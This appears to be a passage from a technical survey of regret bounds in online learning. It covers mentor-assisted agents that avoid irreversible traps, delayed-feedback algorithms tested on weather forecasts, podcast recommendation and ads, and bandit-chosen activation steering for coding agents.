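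The first starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and receives the correct answer in every round. The new agent asks for help at random, k times on average, and runs the algorithm only on those rounds. If the original makes at most R(k) mistakes in k rounds, the new agent makes at most (T/k) · R(k) mistakes in T rounds. Some policy in the known class predicts perfectly because the class includes the mentor's policy, so R(k) is a constant or grows only as ln k. The usual √k growth would be too large for the final result when the states have two or more dimensions.

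The second reduction adds the familiarity test. This gives the earlier algorithm, except that any suitable prediction method can replace Hedge.

The third reduction needs no change to the algorithm. It compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state and runs alongside it. While they are in the same state, their paths can separate only when the agent makes a mistake. A mistake within distance r of a known case changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lr, so the chance that the paths ever separate is at most the total from the second reduction. Separating adds at most T to the regret. The regret is therefore at most T times that total, which is sublinear if the total goes to zero.

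Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove this differently, by splitting regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in the agent's own states. Their definition of regret compares two separate runs, so entering Hell counts against the agent.

With one dimension and T = 1,000,000, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each within 0.001 of a known case. If L = 1, the chance that the paths separate is about 3.2%, and the regret is about 32,000. The agent also asks for help about 32,000 times.

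### What each extra dimension adds

In general, regret and the number of requests for help are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. If the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, the same algorithm has regret of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Regret and requests as a share of 1,000,000 rounds | Rounds needed for a share of 10% |
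|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3.2% | 10^4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10^6 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10^22 |

An agent with ten measurements per state would ask for help in about half the rounds of a million-round game. It may have to ask in each small region of the state space, and the number of such regions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with its dimension.

Permanent mistakes don't seem to cause the high exponent, since Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which every mistake is recoverable. A mentor and local generalisation are enough to remove the assumption that mistakes are recoverable without worsening the rate in T, which is a strong result even if the rate is poor.

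The practical obstacles are more serious. The agent must measure the distance between situations perfectly, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. The finite list of policies also takes a lot of computation to produce. Because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never from rewards, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do better than the mentor.

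### Preparing for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes far less about the environment. What happens next may depend on the entire history, and the agent's set of world-models can be countably infinite, as long as the true model has positive prior probability.

The agent ranks the models by current probability and keeps the most likely ones, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward over those models is highest. This resembles the maximin rule for imprecise models, except that the set of models changes as evidence comes in.

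Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. A familiar action earns 0.6 under all of them, while a new action earns 0.9 under the first and 0 under the others. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two models and takes the familiar action. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and tries the new action.

Such an agent explores very little, so it relies on the mentor to demonstrate better options. In each round it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate what the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor for help when this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. With that margin, if the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, the agent asks with probability 15%. It also asks whenever its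 worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove a safety theorem: if an event has never happened, the agent probably won't be the first to cause it. This theorem covers any event that a program of limited complexity could detect, even if nobody has described the event to the agent.

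The proof uses a hypothetical copy of the true world in which all rewards drop to 0 forever once the event occurs. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no earlier evidence can favour one over the other. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks for help. The probability that this fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's prior probability.

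That formula also shows how much pessimism the guarantee may require. If the prior gives the copy a probability of 2^(−100), as it might for a world that takes 100 bits to describe, getting the failure rate down to 1% requires 1 − β to be about 8 × 10^(−33). The agent would have to take some extremely unlikely worlds seriously, so it would presumably ask for help for a very long time. The theory gives no bound on how long, because its results hold only in the limit.

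The performance theorem compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current state, so an agent already in Hell satisfies it, and only the safety theorem rules out ending up there.

### Trying a policy without living with it

An agent could also request rollouts, which are trial runs of a policy it specifies. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) claims that such an agent can achieve "active regret" of order √T in a large class of environments with traps, using only about ln T steps of rollouts.

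These rates are far better than the others in this section, but they hide a dependence on γ*, a quantity that roughly captures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that because of γ*, both the regret and the number of rollouts are linear in the worst case. The method also requires a finite number of states. Rollouts require a way to run a possibly disastrous policy without causing the disaster, which a human mentor can't provide.

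### When the mentor is wrong or slow

The four approaches ask for different things.

| | Source of help | What the agent must start with | States | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Mentor who never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Finite list of hypotheses, one of them true | Finite | Regret H^(3/4) against the best policy, H^(1/4) requests |
| Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues | Mentor with one fixed policy | Learnable policy class, exact distances | Infinite | Regret and requests T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), against the mentor |
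| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor with a policy from a countable class | Prior that includes the true world | Any history | At least the mentor's value in the limit |
| Maillard and colleagues | Trial runs of any policy | No Bayesian prior | Finite | √T for some environments, linear in the worst case |

The effect of a mentor's mistake depends on the model. In Kosoy's model, the true hypothesis includes the assumption that the mentor never takes a trap action. If the mentor takes even one, the agent assigns that hypothesis probability zero and permanently rules it out.

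The theorem of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues still holds when the mentor is consistently wrong, because the agent only has to match the mentor, even if both do harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this and suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. The theorem doesn't cover occasional mistakes by the mentor, but these should do limited damage. The agent repeats a wrong action only in cases close to the one where the mentor made the mistake, and only if the policy it draws also proposes that action.

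Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers only events that have never happened. If the mentor causes one by accident and rewards continue afterwards, the evidence rules out the imagined copy of the environment in which rewards stop. The agent may then cause the same event again.

In all three mentor models, the mentor shows what it would do. Unlike Christiano's inspector, it doesn't have to judge the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter give a good reason to prefer this approach. A person may be unable to recognise that a complicated sequence of actions ends in disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry out such a sequence.

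The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, and none of the mentor models allows for a delay. Late answers to the random checks should matter little for Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues' agent, since it uses them only to learn and acts without waiting for them. But in an unfamiliar situation it can't act safely until the answer arrives. With one dimension and a million rounds, it meets about 1,000 such situations, leaving out constants. If each answer takes 100 rounds and the agent can pause without harm, it spends a tenth of the rounds waiting. With two dimensions, it meets about 10,000 such situations, and waiting would take up all of the rounds. An agent that can't pause would need a fallback it already knows is safe.

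## How do these methods perform in tests?

A test measures regret on the particular costs that occurred, while a worst-case theorem covers every possible sequence of costs. If the measured regret exceeds the bound by more than chance allows, one of the theorem's assumptions has failed. If it stays far below the bound, a harder sequence may still exist. For example, *Learning Personalized Ad Impact via Contextual Reinforcement Learning under Delayed Rewards* (2025) simulates an advertiser whose rewards arrive late. The theory gives a regret rate of √T for a run of length T, but regret in the simulation grew roughly as T^0.37. At that rate, a run 100 times as long would have 5.5 times the regret instead of ten times. The slower growth in this simulation doesn't show that √T can be improved for every environment.

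Regret is also hard to measure outside simulations, because under bandit feedback nobody sees what the actions not taken would have cost. Weather forecasting is an exception, because once the weather is known, forecasters can score every model's prediction, including those they didn't use.

### Forecasting the missing feedback

*Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) tested delayed learning on forecasts made weeks ahead. Its method builds on optimistic algorithms, in which the agent receives a "hint" (a guess at the next round's costs), adds it to the costs it has already seen, and then chooses as usual.

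Suppose feedback is two rounds late and the agent is about to make its tenth forecast. It has seen a model's costs up to round 7. If the costs in rounds 8 and 9 were 3 and 4, the agent's total for that model is 7 too low. An agent without delay would have the same total if it received a hint that the next cost will be −7. Follow-the-regularised-leader uses only the total, so both agents make the same choice. Delayed learning is therefore optimistic learning with a bad hint, and any regret bound for the optimistic algorithm also applies to the delayed one.

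This also suggests that the agent can reduce the harm from delay by guessing the missing costs as well as the next one. If it assumes 3.5 for each of the three unknown rounds, it adds 10.5 to its total. It then acts like an undelayed agent with a hint of 10.5 − 7 = 3.5, which is a sensible guess.

For a fixed delay D (here the number of rounds, not the total delay), the regret is at most

λψ + (1/λ) Σ_t min(e_t²/2, g_t e_t),

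where ψ is the regulariser's value at the comparator, λ sets how slowly the agent changes its choices, e_t is the error in the hint for all D + 1 unknown rounds, and g_t is the size of the current cost (strictly, of its slope). With perfect hints, the sum is zero. With no hints and costs of at most 1, e_t can be as large as D + 1, but the second expression in the minimum limits each term to D + 1. The best λ then gives regret of order √((D + 1)T), the best possible rate for a fixed delay. The usual analysis of optimistic algorithms has only the squared error, which would give (D + 1)√T.

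The paper turns this idea into three algorithms that need no manual tuning:

- **DORM** gives each model a weight proportional to its lead, which is how much lower its total cost is than the agent's own, including the hint. Models that are behind get no weight. If three models have leads of 3, 1 and −2, their weights are 75%, 25% and 0. Multiplying every lead by ten changes nothing, so there is no learning rate to set. (With many models, the algorithm raises the leads to a power first.)
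- **DORM+** resets negative leads to zero after each update. A model that did badly for months can regain weight as soon as it starts to do better.
- **AdaHedgeD** is a version of Hedge that sets its learning rate from the regret it can attribute to rounds whose feedback has arrived. It starts by following the leading model and becomes more cautious as that regret accumulates.

### Ten years of weather forecasts

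The four tasks in the test were to predict temperature and precipitation in the western United States, each three to four and five to six weeks ahead. The algorithms combined six models, some based on physics and some on machine learning. Each year from 2011 to 2020 was a separate game of 26 forecasts, apart from a few dates with missing data. Feedback arrived two forecasts late at the shorter range and three late at the longer one. The loss for each forecast was its root-mean-square error over 514 locations.

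The table gives average errors over the ten years. All three algorithms use a hint based on the assumption that every missing round resembles the latest one observed. The last column shows DORM+'s average regret per forecast against the model with the lowest ten-year average error.

| Task | DORM+ | DORM | AdaHedgeD | Best model | Worst model | DORM+ minus best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
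| Precipitation, 3–4 weeks | 21.675 | 21.731 | 21.726 | 21.973 | 23.344 | −0.298 |
| Precipitation, 5–6 weeks | 21.838 | 21.957 | 21.868 | 21.993 | 23.257 | −0.155 |
| Temperature, 3–4 weeks | 2.247 | 2.259 | 2.273 | 2.253 | 2.508 | −0.006 |
| Temperature, 5–6 weeks | 2.303 | 2.316 | 2.316 | 2.270 | 2.569 | +0.033 |

All three algorithms beat the best model on precipitation, by up to 1.4%. On temperature, only DORM+ beat it, by a tiny margin and only at the shorter forecast range. Regret is formally measured against the best model of each year, which is harder to match because a different model can be best each year.

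Regret can be negative here because the agent blends forecasts. If one model is two degrees too warm and another is two degrees too cold, their average is right. Flaspohler and colleagues note that an equal blend of all six models is competitive, especially at the longer range, so some of the gain probably comes from averaging rather than learning.

The worst-case guarantee is much weaker than the performance seen in tests. For six models, 26 forecasts and a delay of two, the bound for interleaved Hedge allows average regret of about 0.32 times the largest gap between two models' errors on any date. The errors of the best and worst precipitation models differ by 1.37 on average, so the bound allows regret of at least 0.44 per forecast, whereas DORM+'s regret was −0.30.

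Interleaving did slightly worse than a single copy of DORM+ in all four tasks, as expected, since each copy learns from only six to nine forecasts a year. The largest difference was 21.720 against 21.675.

Hints lowered DORM+'s error in every task, by about 0.6% for precipitation at the shorter range (from 21.796 to 21.675) and by 0.2% to 0.5% in the other three. With AdaHedgeD, the same hints made three of the four results slightly worse. Another test in the paper used an agent that learns how to combine several kinds of hint. It avoided the worst kind in each year but didn't beat the simple rule of repeating the latest observation.

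DUB, a more cautious version of AdaHedgeD, sets its regularisation from upper bounds on the regret instead of the tighter estimates AdaHedgeD uses. This caution was a drawback in one temperature task, where DUB's final regularisation strength λ was 143, compared with 3 for AdaHedgeD, and it gave all six models almost equal weight.

### Predicting a 60-day reward from its first days

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to. It measures success by how many days a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A system that waits for this number gets no feedback on a new show for two months.

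*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) predicts the final number from whatever part of the 60 days has passed. A statistical model fitted to older shows relates early listening to later listening. Each day, it updates its prediction for each new show and the uncertainty of that prediction. The algorithm then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each show from the current predictions and recommends the show with the highest draw.

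For K shows, the expected regret per user on a given day is at most

e^(−V) · σ√(2K ln K / (c + N)),

plus a small rounding error. N is the number of earlier users whose 60 days are complete, σ measures how much rewards vary between users, and c reflects what the agent knew at the start. V measures how much the early signals reveal about a show beyond what the complete records already do. If V is 0.69, the bound is half what it would be without early signals. During the first 60 days N is zero, so without early signals the bound doesn't fall at all, however many people use the service.

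Zhang and colleagues first simulated the problem with real listening records for 200 shows. Regret appeared to be sublinear for every algorithm except one that used only whether listeners returned on the second day. An algorithm that waited for the full reward did about as badly as that one until day 60. The new method did only slightly worse than an imaginary algorithm that saw all 60 days of data immediately. The new method's advantage disappeared when the simulation replaced the fitted model with uninformative starting assumptions.

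Spotify then ran a two-month randomised trial with hundreds of millions of users. The trial compared two systems for ranking a shelf of up to 20 unfamiliar podcasts on the app's home page. Both multiplied the chance that a user would try a show by the number of days the user was expected to listen to it afterwards. The control system estimated those days only from completed 60-day records, while the new one also used partial records. Zhang and colleagues report substantial improvements, and Spotify adopted the method after this and later tests.

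The regret bound applies to Thompson sampling, which explores at random, and doesn't cover the system in the trial. That system always ranked shows by their predicted value and didn't explore deliberately, though it could still learn about new shows because people also found them elsewhere in the app, such as by searching. Even for Thompson sampling, the bound is not a worst-case guarantee, because it averages over the model's prior distribution of shows and assumes bell-shaped distributions. The trial compared two systems and did not measure regret.

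Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, ran a smaller test on advertisements whose results arrive late. In *LDACP* (2024), one group's bids were based on the number of sales or other responses recorded so far, and the other group's bids were based on a prediction of the eventual total. Over five days, using the prediction improved the cost compliance rate (roughly, how often campaigns keep to their target cost) by 2.29%.

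An early signal can also make decisions worse. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a deployed bandit that learned from a same-day signal instead of later conversions. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert, but the actions that produced the most signals tended to produce the fewest conversions, with a correlation of about −0.8, so the bandit favoured the worst actions. Counting the signal over a longer period reversed the correlation. The bandit could have had low regret on the same-day signal while choosing badly for conversions.

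A deployed system can be designed so that a regret bound covers it. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a system that chooses how many ads to show with each search. It runs the adaptive algorithm for 90% of users and shows fixed numbers of ads to the other 10%, so it keeps collecting data on every option. The paper proves a high-probability regret bound for this design against a comparator that can change over time. Regret estimated using the fixed groups was close to zero for the most common searches.

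### Coding agents that learn only at the end of a task

*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies hints to a current language-model agent. The agent works on a programming task for up to 256 turns, each with some reasoning and a tool call. A bandit algorithm outside the model chooses one of eight settings for "activation steering", which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. The algorithm learns only at the end how well the task went, and the result doesn't show which turns helped.

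Before each turn, the algorithm receives a hint about every setting, based on how close that setting would keep the model's activity to a range associated with good behaviour. To learn from the final result, the algorithm has to use the same setting for a whole task reasonably often, so it draws its random numbers once per task and reuses them at every turn. Its choice then changes only when the probabilities shift enough. When one setting lasts for the whole task, the algorithm corrects the hints without bias by subtracting them from the total reward and dividing the difference by the probability that the setting would last, as Exp3 would.

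For K settings and tasks of at most L turns, the regret is of order

√(KV) + KL ln(1 + T/(KL)).

V now measures the squared errors in the hints, weighted by task length, so more accurate hints lower the first term. Luan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower order for that term in the worst case.

They tested the method with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the share of tasks solved, using the better of two steering methods.

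| Method | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| One fixed setting | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Exp3, one setting per task | 62.0% | 31.5% |
| Luan and colleagues' algorithm | 65.0% | 34.8% |

The gain over a fixed setting is 15 tasks on the first benchmark and two on the second. With 500 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so these results are encouraging but not conclusive.

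The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a test this short. Terminal-Bench allowed at most 128 turns per task, or 11,392 in total. With the constants in the proof, the bound for the simpler version of the algorithm is about 25,200 even if every hint is perfect.

Luan and colleagues measured regret only in simulations, where rewards varied randomly but the best setting had a fixed average advantage. After 100 million turns, their algorithm's regret was about 55,500, compared with 287,500 for Exp3 with the best learning rate. In a run of 10 million turns, their algorithm did almost as well when the hints were pure noise, so most of its lead in that run can't have come from accurate hints.

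### When the language model makes the choices

In Luan and colleagues' experiment, the regret is that of the bandit algorithm, not the language model. Park and colleagues began to study the regret of language models themselves in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), which covers online learning problems and repeated games. Later work has also used regret as a training signal. A 2025 follow-up by Park and colleagues found that such training can help models adapt when they act alone, according to *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026). The 2026 paper's own result is theoretical and concerns a very small attention model. One solution that this training can reach in that model is a known learning rule, smoothed fictitious play, with a step size of order 1/√T, the same order as Hedge's learning rate.

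*TextBandit* (2025) measured the regret of four small models on bandit problems described in words. Qwen3-4B's regret fell quickly as it found the best action, while Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-2 and the larger Qwen3-8B had high regret. All four had their lowest regret with four actions and their highest with five, which doesn't fit the theory, where regret grows steadily with the number of actions. Because the models were so small, we can infer little from these results about the strongest current systems.

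No published test appears to measure the regret of a current language model making its own repeated choices with delayed feedback. Feedback can also be missing in most rounds, as when a service can check only a few answers. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) gives an algorithm for this case that chooses among language models with sublinear regret. If the algorithm can check 500 answers in 10,000 rounds, it checks one answer for every 20 times it uses a particular model.

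### How well the tests fit the theorems

| Assumption | Weather forecasts | Podcasts | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded costs | No fixed limit on errors | Yes, at most 60 days | Yes, by assumption |
| Fixed set of actions | Yes, six models | No, new shows keep appearing | Yes, eight settings |
| Known arrival of feedback | Yes, two or three forecasts late | Yes, day by day | Yes, at the end of the task |
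| Comparator | Best single model | None in the trial | Best fixed setting |

The feedback in all three settings is easier to handle than in much of the theory, because it arrives on a known schedule and the agent knows which decisions it belongs to. The weather algorithms don't need to know a limit on costs in advance, but the costs were mild in practice. The worst precipitation model's average error was only 6% above the best one's.

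Changing the set of actions matters more. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues kept 60 shows available and replaced the oldest one every day. The algorithm that waited for full rewards never caught up, because each show left before its first results were complete. The method that used early signals had less than half as much regret.

Luan and colleagues' theorem also assumes an oblivious adversary, which the table leaves out. Coding agents break this assumption because, in a real task, a bad edit at turn 5 changes what the agent has to do at turn 50. Policy regret would be the right measure here, as in the fishing example.

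The best fixed setting may also be a low standard. In a small trial, Luan and colleagues ran five settings of one steering method on the same four tasks. Four settings solved two tasks each and the fifth solved one, but choosing the best setting for each task would have solved three.
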